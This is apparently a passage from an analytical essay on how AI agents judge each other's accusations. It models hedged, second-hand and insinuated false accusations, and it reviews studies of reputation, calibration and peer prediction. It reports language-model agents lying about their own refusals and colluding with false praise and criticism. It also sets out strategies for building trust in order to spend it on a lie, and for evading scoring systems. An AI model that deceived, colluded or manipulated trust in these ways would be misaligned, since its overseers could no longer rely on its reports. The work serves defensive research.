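If B has a bias of 1 point, meaning it wants to shift A's suspicion by that much, it can credibly use seven different words to express its confidence. With a bias of 5 points it can use three, and with a bias of 25 points or more, A learns nothing from B's wording. Asking B for a percentage wouldn't give A any more precision here, though percentages often work better than hedges when the speaker has no stake. The calculation assumes that A knows how biased B is, which may be the hardest thing for A to find out.

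In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel considered a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can benefit from telling the truth when little is at stake, because this builds the credibility it needs to lie when more is at stake. If B has made twenty accurate reports about misnamed files, A has learned less than it might think about whether to believe B when B accuses its main rival of fraud.

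Reputation can also distort the reports of a speaker that has no stake in the decision. *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, shows that experts who care only about appearing well informed can credibly convey only part of what they know. Suppose that agents like C alter logs 10% of the time and that B sees an alert from the monitor in the earlier examples, which flags 80% of altered logs and 20% of unaltered ones. The alert raises the probability of guilt to 31%. If B accuses C, it will be wrong 69% of the time, so if B wants to look accurate, it would do better to vouch for C and not mention the alert. B would give this false praise without bearing A any ill will or gaining anything from C.

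Agent B can hedge by writing that agent C "may have" altered the log. This lets B pass on the alert without risking its reputation if C is innocent, but an agent with no evidence can write the same sentence.

### The payoffs from hedging

Suppose a blunt accusation against C is worth 10 units to B, because A then stops working with C, and costs B 20 if A discovers that it was false. A hedged accusation is worth only 6, but costs 2 if A discovers that it was false. A discovers half of all false accusations. If B believes with probability *p* that C is guilty, it can expect

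blunt: 10 − 0.5 × 20 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*

hedged: 6 − 0.5 × 2 × (1 − *p*) = 5 + *p*

| B's belief that C is guilty | Expected payoff, blunt | Expected payoff, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (B made it up) | 0 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 |

The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 5/9, or about 56%. Below that, hedging has the higher payoff. B therefore speaks bluntly when it is fairly sure, as the commitment account predicts, and a listener can learn something from a blunt accusation. A hedged accusation is harder to interpret, because hedging is the best choice both for an agent with honest doubts and for one that is making the accusation up.

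More checking would not solve this. If A discovered every false accusation, a fabricator would lose 10 by speaking bluntly but would still gain 4 by hedging, and honest speakers would hedge unless they were at least 78% sure. If A discovered fewer than 22% of false accusations, even fabricators would do better to speak bluntly. So if few agents in a group hedge, it may mean that nobody checks their accusations.

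A harsher penalty for hedged mistakes would have a different drawback, because honest doubters would stop hedging and start saying "definitely". To make a hedged fabrication unprofitable, A would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 12. For anyone with any evidence, the expected payoff from hedging would then be 6*p*, which is less than the 10*p* from saying "definitely".

The gains of 10 and 6 assume that blunt accusations persuade more than hedged ones. That fits the older model judges described earlier, most of which were less likely to accept a correct answer when it contained a hedge. But the assumption may be wrong for claims about motives. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite research in which people preferred a confident speaker on matters that someone could know and a cautious speaker on matters that nobody could. "I can't be certain, but I think C meant to mislead us" might then persuade A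 more than a flat statement. If a hedged accusation also gained B 10, B would do better to hedge whenever it was less than certain.

### When listeners discount hedges

A could respond by checking how often hedged accusations have been true. Suppose that B's gain is proportional to how likely A thinks the accusation is to be true, so a gain of 6 means that A treats a hedged accusation as 60% likely. A then finds that half of the past hedged accusations came from fabricators and were all false, while the rest came from honest speakers who were 50% sure and were right half the time. Only 25% of all the hedged accusations were true, so A now treats a new one as 25% likely, and B's gain from making it falls to 2.5.

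A fabricator still expects 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from a hedged accusation, which is better than saying nothing. An honest doubter expects 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 from hedging but 5 from speaking bluntly, so the discount makes honest doubters stop hedging first. Hedged accusations are then never true, so A ignores them, and fabricators stop making them because they lose 1 unit on each. But the honest doubters are now making blunt accusations, half of which are false, and A can no longer tell from the wording that the speaker is unsure.

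Keeping a separate record for each speaker works better, provided that A discounts both hedged and blunt accusations. The fabricator's hedges are never true, so they gain nothing. The honest doubter's hedges are true half the time and bring an expected 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Its blunt accusations would also be true half the time, but they would gain only 5 and lose an expected 5, so hedging is the better choice. A wouldn't need a long record to tell the two speakers apart, since the honest doubter has only a 3% chance of being wrong five times in a row.

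A fabricator can defeat such a record by mixing in true accusations, which gives it a reason to understate its confidence on purpose. Suppose that B is certain about four minor accusations but words them all as "probably", and this raises the weight that A gives to B's "probably" from 60% to 80%. A false accusation with the same wording would then gain B 8 − 1 = 7 units instead of 5. B gives up as much as 4 units on each true accusation that it hedges, or 16 in all, to gain 2 more from the lie. The plan would be worthwhile only if the lie concerned something more than eight times as important as the minor accusations, which is the situation in Sobel's theory.

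Ordinary calibration scores would show B's early reports as too cautious, which sounds harmless. Human listeners also seem to treat excess caution as harmless, judging by the unconfident witness who lost no trust after being right. A would have to score B's most serious accusations separately, as it should also do with B's accusations against rivals.

### Vague sources, friendly praise and leading questions

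Agents can also reduce the risk of blame without hedging. If B writes "I was told that C altered the log" and C turns out to be innocent, B can say that it only passed on what it had heard. This usually makes the accusation less persuasive, as Pozzi and Mazzarella cite studies in which people were less likely to trust second-hand claims than first-hand ones. However, people accepted a second-hand claim more readily if the original source was credible and close to the speaker. A fabricator therefore has reason to write "an agent that works closely with C told me" without naming the agent, because A could ask a named agent, and that agent could deny it.

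Allies can support each other in a similar way. Suppose B tells A that D "has always seemed reliable", and D says the same about B. If hedged praise gains its subject 6 units, and the speaker loses 2 when A discovers that it was false, then each of them gains 5 on average if A discovers half of the false praise. Even if A discovered all of it, each would still gain 4. As with a false boast, A may discover false praise by hiring D and seeing D fail. But D may also fail because of bad luck, and B said only that D had seemed reliable so far.

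A question or an implication carries even less risk. B might ask, "Has anyone checked whether C closed the test log without saving?" This asserts nothing about C, so a scorer that compares claims with outcomes can't score it. A true statement such as "C was the last to open the log before the results changed" can raise the same suspicion. Pozzi and Mazzarella note that speakers can later deny having meant what they implied, although an implausible denial can damage trust too.

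Suppose B could gain 4 units at no risk by asking such a question. A fabricator would still prefer a hedged accusation worth 5 units. But if A discounts hedges and the accusation's expected payoff falls to 1.5, the fabricator would do better to ask the question. Penalising one kind of evasive wording may therefore lead fabricators to use another that is harder to score.

Tests of AI deception rarely cover statements that are technically true but misleading. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, examined 50 benchmarks and found that all test for false statements and nine test for leaving out relevant facts. Only three touch on misleading but true statements, and none makes them its main subject. A model that does well on these benchmarks could still be good at casting doubt on a rival by implication.

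### Liars in a donation game

In the closest experiments with language models, agents publish judgements of each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called ALIGN and tests it with eight models. In its main game, nine agents meet in pairs. One agent, the donor, can give up 1 unit so that the other, the recipient, gets 5. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor, which all the other agents can read. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit only if its generosity becomes known.

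The messages made agents more generous. When the game had no announced end, donors running on OpenAI's o4-mini never gave without the messages and gave in 98% of rounds with them. For donors running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the messages raised the rate from 8% to 60%.

Each recipient chose one of five tones for its message: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. The tone showed how strongly the recipient approved of the donor, not how sure it was of the facts. It had no reason to be unsure, since it knew whether it had received a donation. ALIGN therefore includes honest witnesses and liars but no honest doubters, the group that a fabricator can be mistaken for in the payoff model.

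Some recipients published false messages without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor that had given nothing ("Jack cooperated this round!"), and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had given and advised others not to cooperate with it. Neither message was hedged. Since these recipients had no obvious motive to deceive, the messages may have been mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never gave anything, falsely praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents were still better off on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents that checked public messages against their own experience and gave less to the colluders as their refusals added up.

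These colluders were easier to catch than a careful liar would be, because they refused to give every time they were donors, and each refusal gave another agent first-hand evidence against them. A pair that donated reliably and lied about only one rival would leave much less evidence. The comparison of average payoffs doesn't show whether the false criticism hurt the agents it named.

In another version, donors could also report their own conduct. These claims are about the speaker itself, but they show how readily the models lied to protect their reputations. The last column estimates the share of refusals that donors misreported, which is the share of false reports divided by the share of refusals. The estimate assumes that donors who gave never reported refusing.

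| Model | Donor gave | Donor's report was honest | Refusals misreported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 64% |

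The honesty rates are misleading on their own, because a donor that gave had nothing to hide. GPT-4o mini has a 91% honesty rate, but it seems to have misreported nearly all of its few refusals. The estimates for GPT-4o mini and o4-mini rest on only about a dozen refusals each, and all eight models are well behind current ones.

In one round, Qwen3-235B expected the recipient to contradict its lie but reasoned that "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly". The lie could work without convincing anyone if it made the true report look doubtful, and a hedged accusation against an honest witness could do the same. The strategy failed over the whole game. Qwen's agents earned nothing, while agents running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek gave every time and earned the most.

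These experiments didn't vary how sure an accuser sounded while keeping the accusation and evidence the same. Researchers could do so by giving recipients evidence with a known error rate, as in the staged log test described earlier, and letting them choose between "definitely" and "possibly". Some recipients would benefit from the donor's downfall. The results would show whether interested agents choose "possibly" for accusations they have made up, how much each wording harms an innocent donor, and how much trust the accuser loses once the truth is known.

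### Mostly praise

Agents in a similar system mostly praised each other. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, in which 20 agents form opinions of each other from direct encounters and gossip, and choose whom to stay connected to. In a scenario about joining a voluntary energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues say that people, by contrast, prefer negative gossip. However, about 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so much of the praise may have been deserved.

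If agents praise nearly everyone, their praise carries little information. Suppose half of all agents are reliable, and others praise 95% of the reliable ones and 85% of the unreliable ones. Praise for an agent would then raise the chance that it is reliable only from 50% to 53%, while criticism would lower it to 25%. In such a group, a single false criticism can seriously damage an agent's reputation, while false praise from an ally does little to improve it.

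The damage false gossip does depends on whether listeners have other information. When Ren and colleagues removed gossip from RepuNet but kept reputations based on direct encounters, cooperation fell only slightly in all three scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 93% to 90%, whereas removing reputations but keeping gossip cut it to 46%. Agents that can judge their partners first-hand therefore seem to need gossip less, which should also limit what a liar can gain. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the experiment didn't test false gossip as an attack.

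### An accusation sent through someone else's agent

The rewards and penalties described so far fall on the agent that makes the accusation, so a person who controls or deceives that agent can avoid them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested agents that had email accounts, chat access and lasting memory. One researcher impersonated an agent's owner, gave it a fabricated and very serious accusation against a named person, and told it to warn as many others as possible. The agent emailed everyone on its contact list and other people too. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented this.

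The accusation concerned a human, and the agent believed it was following its owner's instructions, so the case is not evidence about agents that lie for their own benefit. But it exposes a weakness in the commitment account. The recipients had reason to trust an agent they knew, but the impostor who made up the accusation risked nothing, because the agent would have been the one to lose their trust.

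Agents in the same study also warned each other without being told to. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, while Mira complied. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and both became more cautious. The warning was fair, because the researcher had been testing them.

Their handling of another accusation was less reassuring. A researcher emailed the two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account the email accused, then treated each other's agreement as further support. If the accusation had been true, the impostor could have given the same reply.

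## Training, track records and cross-checks

Doug and Mira treated each other's agreement as evidence, although neither knew how often the other was right. A developer who controls both agents can train them to state their confidence accurately and to act on what they hear. A listener without that control can keep a record of which speakers have been right, or compare reports from agents that examined the evidence separately. The experiments below cover agents' answers to questions and their confidence in those answers, but not their claims about another agent's conduct.

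### Training the speaker and the listener

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes MASCAL, a training method for agents that pass work along a chain. An upstream agent answers all or part of a question and sends a report to a downstream agent, which gives the final answer. The report includes a probability that the upstream answer is right.

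Each agent's output has two segments. In the task segment, the agent reasons, searches if it can, and answers. In the confidence segment, it writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer and then chooses between two markers, one for high confidence and one for low. The software calculates the probability *c* from the scores *z* that the model gives the two markers:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*_high − *z*_low))

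If the high marker scores 1.1 more than the low one, *c* is 75%.

The two segments earn separate rewards. The task segment earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence segment earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², the version of the Brier score that A paid B in the hiring example. The model attempts each question eight times, and training makes the text of the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Because each reward affects only its own segment, an agent that gives a wrong answer with low confidence is still rewarded for the low confidence.

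Training also adjusts the probability directly, by minimising

loss = −[*Y* log *c* + (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *c*)]

A wrong answer costs 1.39 at 75% confidence and 4.61 at 99%, so this loss is especially hard on false certainty.

Fan and colleagues train the upstream agent first. They then freeze it and train the downstream agent on its reports, so that the downstream agent meets realistic mistakes and doubts. To teach it to use the confidence figure, they look for the points in each attempt where the figure made a difference. They compare the probability of each word when the agent can see the figure with its probability when the software hides it. The word's weight in task training is then

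*w* = 1 + 0.5 × (*s* − average *s*), where *s* = tanh |log(probability with the figure / probability without it)|

Suppose the downstream agent has a 60% chance of starting another search when it sees a low figure and a 30% chance when it sees none. Then *s* is 0.6. If the average for the attempt is 0.1, the decision to search gets a weight of 1.25. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces that decision 25% more strongly than it otherwise would.

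The table compares MASCAL with agents that had the same roles and trained on the same tasks but did not pass on confidence figures. The last two columns show the results when the researchers hid the upstream agent's figure from the trained downstream agent or replaced it with a random one.

| Task | Accuracy without confidence | Accuracy with MASCAL | Brier score of final confidence, without and with | Accuracy, figure hidden | Accuracy, figure random |
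|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, one upstream report | 47.5% | 59.0% | 0.450, 0.195 | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Document search, two upstream reports | 54.8% | 61.5% | 0.397, 0.194 | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Reviewing answers to logic questions | 73.9% | 76.6% | 0.227, 0.149 | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Reviewing answers to mathematics questions | 72.9% | 78.7% | 0.261, 0.082 | 77.4% | 73.1% |

In the search tasks, hiding the confidence figure removed most of the gain. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agent had always trained with the figure present. Reviewers lost little without it, probably because they could judge the proposed solution for themselves. By the same reasoning, agent A would benefit most from agent B's confidence when A can't open the log that B cites.

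Training a listener to use confidence can reduce accuracy if the speaker's confidence figures are poor. In the task with two reports, leaving out the direct loss when training the downstream agent cut accuracy to 51.8%, below that of the agents that passed on no confidence.

The trained agents also worked in longer chains than they had trained on. With three handovers, their Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.674 for agents that passed on no confidence. But only 20% of the answers were right, so a constant confidence of 20% would have scored about 0.161, which is slightly better. MASCAL's confidence figures still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

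Written percentages did much worse than the marker scores. When upstream agents were trained to write a probability, the AUROC on the logic questions was 0.50, no better than chance. MASCAL needs access to the models' scores, control over the training of both agents, and answers that someone can mark. Agents from different companies usually exchange text, and one company may not let another see its model's scores. All of MASCAL's agents started as copies of Qwen3-8B. To train agents to make accusations this way, a developer would need many staged cases in which the culprit is known.

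### Learning to hedge by working together

Agents can also learn to hedge without a reward for confidence, if hedging helps the group. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) introduced *collaborative self-play*, in which an agent with no tools asks two helpers a factual question. One can search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each labels its reply as an answer or a hedge. The group receives a single reward for the quality of the final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

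All three agents were copies of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers sampled 32 attempts at each question, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best attempt that used that sequence. Choosing by the average made them less likely to train on lucky guesses.

A simplified game shows why the labels become informative. Suppose the medical helper is right 80% of the time when it searches, the Wikipedia helper is right 30% of the time when it searches, and either is right 25% of the time when it guesses. A helper that searches incurs a penalty of 0.1. If both search and answer confidently, the asker chooses between them at random and is right 55% of the time. If the Wikipedia helper guesses and hedges instead, the asker follows the medical helper and is right 80% of the time. Neither helper can then do better by changing its behaviour. But if no search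 improved on guessing by more than the penalty, both would guess and hedge, and the asker couldn't use the labels to decide whom to follow.

After training, the model searched on 10% to 48% of questions, depending on the tool and the questions, compared with at least 96% before. Its scores were mostly similar or better, although it searched too little on one unfamiliar set of questions about obscure subjects. When it had to rely on memory, its decisions to answer or hedge tracked accuracy almost as well as those of a model trained directly on which answers were right.

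This link became much weaker when the asker could see which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then learn that the medical helper was usually right about medicine and ignore the labels, so the helpers had less reason to use them accurately. Listeners need to know who sent each reply to keep a track record, but knowing this can also weaken the senders' incentive to express uncertainty accurately.

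Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models directly on their stated confidence. Five copies of a model debated a question for five rounds and gave their confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. One reward was a logarithmic score like MASCAL's loss, and another was for reaching the right answer after reading the other copies' answers and confidence. They compared this with training that rewarded only right answers, and started both kinds of debate from a deliberately varied set of answers. Confidence training did better in 15 of 16 comparisons across two small models, by 1.6 percentage points on average.

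Zhu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of debate, that giving more weight to confident answers moves the group towards the truth on average. Without this weighting, discussion leaves the agents' average belief in the right answer unchanged. The proof assumes that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. A group with confident liars may not meet that condition, and the weighting could then move it towards a false accusation.

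### Cooperative training and conflicting interests

The agents in these experiments had no reason to mislead each other. Suppose that the Wikipedia helper in the game also earned a bonus *k* whenever the asker used its reply. If it hedges its guess honestly, the group is right 80% of the time. If it labels the guess as an answer, the asker chooses at random, the group is right 52.5% of the time, and the helper gets the bonus half the time. Lying pays if

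0.525 + 0.5*k* > 0.8, or *k* > 0.55

If the medical helper were right only 40% of the time, any bonus above 0.15 would be enough, because the lie would reduce the shared reward by less. Further training with such a bonus would teach the model not to report its uncertainty.

A model that trained cooperatively and was then frozen wouldn't learn this through training, but it might infer it from its instructions. When six agents competed for two places in the experiment described earlier, telling them about the benefit of selection raised their stated confidence by 22 points. Those agents hadn't been trained cooperatively, and nobody seems to have tested whether such training would have kept them honest. Marker scores may be harder to manipulate than a written percentage, but the model writes its analysis just before choosing a marker, so a biased analysis could change the scores too.

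Cooperative training needs a developer who controls all the agents and can keep their rewards aligned after deployment. Agents owned by competing companies rarely meet either condition.

### Replacing "probably" with a hit rate

If another company runs agent B, agent A can't retrain it, but A can record how often B's claims have proved true. Suppose A has checked 12 claims that B labelled "probably" and found 5 of them true. If A began by treating every possible hit rate as equally likely (a uniform prior), its estimate for the next such claim is

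(5 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 6/14 ≈ 43%

The formula adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss so that A doesn't expect B to always be right after a single true claim. After 12 claims, B's real hit rate is still quite uncertain, with a 95% chance that it lies between 19% and 68%. But 12 claims are enough to reject the usual reading of "probably" as 75%, because a speaker with a real hit rate of 75% would have only a 1.4% chance of getting 5 or fewer right out of 12.

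If A knows how other agents perform, it can start from a better guess. Suppose claims marked "probably" are right 70% of the time across all agents, and A gives this average the weight of ten claims. A's estimate for B is then (7 + 5) / (10 + 12), or 55%.

A should keep a separate hit rate for each word, since B may use "probably" carefully and "definitely" carelessly. It should also keep separate rates for claims about rivals and for different kinds of task, because the meaning of a hedge changes from one kind of task to another. Each division leaves less data in each group. Dividing 60 checked claims by three words, two kinds of task, and whether the claim is about a rival leaves an average of only five per group.

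Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, deals with sparse data by borrowing from the rest of the same speaker's record. The method divides stated confidence into three bands. For each model and band, it keeps a running average of accuracy, *a*, and another of stated confidence, *m*. It then corrects a new figure *c* to

*c* × *a* / *m*

If a model's claims in the top confidence band average 90% confidence but only 60% are right, its next claim at 90% is lowered to 60%. Each new outcome counts for 4% of the running average, so older results gradually lose influence.

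When a band has few outcomes, MARGIN blends the band's ratio with the ratio for the model's whole record. The band's ratio gets a weight of *n* / (*n* + 100), where *n* is the number of outcomes in the band, and the overall ratio gets the rest. With 25 outcomes, a band ratio of 0.67 and an overall ratio of 0.9, the blended ratio is 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85. The next time the model states 90% confidence, MARGIN adjusts it to 77%, instead of the 60% that the band's ratio alone would give.

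Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that stated their confidence in their own answers. On BigCodeBench, a set of difficult programming tasks, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.69). When one model solved a task and another failed, the more confident one was right 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. Correcting the stated confidence raised this to 63.4%. With the correction, a vote weighted by confidence chose a working program on 27.9% of tasks, up from 13.9%.

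Armstrong also tested a change of domain, moving nine of the models from easier programming problems to BigCodeBench. MARGIN's calibration error on BigCodeBench was 13.0 points, compared with 66.8 for uncorrected confidence and 15.3 for the best of five other correction methods. Because MARGIN kept learning from outcomes on the new tasks, this result measures its recovery from a change rather than how well an old record transfers. When all 18 models were used and the methods started on BigCodeBench with no history, four of the other five methods were better calibrated than MARGIN.

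Missing outcomes were a bigger problem. In one test, MARGIN received feedback on each new task only about whether the model with the highest corrected confidence was right, and its calibration error on the programming tasks rose by 30 to 34 points. A would have a similar problem if it investigated only the accusations it already believed, because it would never learn that it had been too sceptical of some speakers. It could avoid this by checking a random sample of claims, as audited scoring does.

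Hit rates therefore need outcomes for a fair sample of claims. They also work best when speakers don't adapt to them. Armstrong's models never saw their corrections, and the study doesn't cover strategic behaviour.

### Trust built up in order to be spent

An agent that has its peers' track records may still ignore them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models the earlier answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training, the models got many more questions right with the peers' help. The researchers then switched the peers, so the reliable one was wrong on the new question. In most cases accuracy barely changed, so the models had been judging the new answers and mostly ignoring the track records.

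Their remedy divides the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. In one version, the model must also name the most reliable peer, and smaller models are rewarded in training for naming the right one. The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, contains questions and answers but no grades, so the model has to judge the old answers itself.

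In the hardest test, one peer was always right and three others defended wrong answers containing subtle errors. The history given to each model covered five earlier rounds. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right alone, 90% with the peers' answers but no history, and 100% with the two-stage method. Qwen3-8B didn't improve, scoring 52.5% alone and 50% with the method. The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. The peers were also unusually easy to tell apart, since real agents are rarely always right or always wrong.

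The method made models use a peer's track record, but it also made them more vulnerable when a reliable peer started giving wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% in that case. Zhou and colleagues warn that a trusted peer may later fail or come under someone else's control.

A plain hit rate has the same weakness. Suppose agent B makes 38 minor accusations, all of them true, and agent A's estimate of B's reliability reaches 39/40, or 97.5%. B then falsely accuses agent C of fraud, and A believes it. When A discovers the lie, its estimate falls only to 39/41, or about 95%. Scoring serious accusations separately, as suggested earlier, would limit how much B's record on minor accusations makes A trust it on serious ones.

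A could also make trust fall faster than it rises, but this penalises honest agents. Armstrong works out where a running average settles if a hit counts for *u* and a miss for *d*, and the speaker's real hit rate is θ:

average = *u*θ / (*u*θ + *d*(1 − θ))

If a miss counts twice as much as a hit, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time ends up with an estimate of 67%.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines reputation with a check on each new answer. Suppose three trusted agents each have a weight of 0.8 and seven newer ones each have 0.3. If the trusted agents falsely accuse C and the others clear it, a reputation-weighted vote goes against C, 2.4 to 2.1. MiniRep would first compare each report with the others, have a small model assess its content, and look for signs of manipulation. If these checks halved the weight of the three accusers, the vote would favor C, 2.1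 to 1.2. MiniRep also limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model, so that copies of one model can't pass as independent sources.

In the tests, ten agents, three of which could be malicious, answered 100 questions from each of three datasets. Across seven kinds of attack and various choices of agents, MiniRep got 62.0% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. On programming tasks, the scores under attack were almost equal (78.2% and 77.9%), and MiniRep did slightly worse than the best alternative when nobody attacked.

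Zhang and colleagues also examined agents that first earned trust and then exploited it. In eight such tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. Each win was by only 1 to 3 percentage points, or one to three tasks. Checking the current answer may help, but these results don't show that it prevents agents from doing harm with trust they earned earlier.

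Accusations would be harder for MiniRep to check than mathematics. It updates reputations based on agreement between agents and its own checks, without using the correct answers, so a false story that many agents repeat could improve the reputations of those who spread it. In the ALIGN experiments, by contrast, agents could compare gossip with how others had treated them.

Reputation also fails if agents can change their names. An agent with one true claim out of eight has an estimated hit rate of 20%, but changing its name resets this to 50%. A could start every newcomer at 20%, which would remove the benefit of a new name but leave honest newcomers with little influence. MiniRep assumes that agents keep their identities and that the system has a record of which ones share a model. An agent registry could supply this information, but only if it can stop one operator from registering many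 supposedly separate agents.

### When nobody learns the truth

Track records depend on someone finding out which claims were true. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honest reports without this information. Their method, called peer prediction, rewards a reporter based on how well its report predicts another reporter's.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that C altered the log, and agents B and D each have a separate monitor with the same 80% and 20% alert rates as before. If B sees an alert, the chance that D also sees one is

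0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If B sees no alert, the chance that D sees one is 32%. A asks each agent privately whether its monitor raised an alert. A then uses B's report to forecast whether D will report an alert, putting the chance at 68% if B reported one and 32% if B didn't. A rewards B for that forecast using the same version of the Brier score, counting an alert from D as 1 and no alert as 0.

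If D is honest, B expects 0.78 for truthfully reporting an alert and 0.65 for denying it. When B sees no alert, it likewise expects more for saying so than for claiming there was one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though A never finds out whether C altered the log.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose B and D both report an alert every time without looking at their monitors. Given one agent's alert, A forecasts a 68% chance that the other will report one too. The other always does, so each earns 1 − 0.32², or 0.90, and neither gains by changing its report. A learns nothing from their reports, yet they earn more than honest agents would.

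Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a later version of peer prediction to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source earns the improvement:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the expert knows that everyone always reports an alert, seeing one report doesn't improve its forecast of another, so the source earns nothing. Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that honest reporting is an equilibrium in which every agent earns at least as much as in any other equilibrium. It assumes that all agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem lets those beliefs differ if there are many participants and experts from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion.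 If B and D secretly agree to report alerts while the expert still expects honesty, they can earn more than honest agents.

The researchers tested the models on questions with known answers, but used those answers only to measure the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, which reduced its accuracy. Training it on peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, a model that judged answers directly did worse than chance at spotting deceivers 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

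These results concern answers to questions, where a wrong answer often predicts other models' answers poorly. But copies of the same model may make the same mistake about a third party. If B and D misread the same log line in the same way, B's false report predicts D's very well, and another agent that reads the line correctly may score worse than either. Huang and colleagues found that talking first can add to such shared mistakes.

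C's existing reputation creates a similar problem. Suppose half of all agents have a bad reputation, and B and D accuse exactly those agents without reading any logs. Their reports always match, so each earns an average of 0.69 under the improvement score, compared with 0.07 for agents that honestly report what their monitors show. B and D don't need to agree in advance, since both can see C's reputation. An old accusation could then keep producing new ones that look like independent support.

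Peer prediction needs at least two witnesses with separate evidence, and it works best if they run on different models and report before they confer. Occasional checks against the truth would help A notice if the witnesses had started basing their reports on C's reputation. If B was the only witness to what C did, A has no second report to compare and has to rely on B's track record or find a log that B didn't write.
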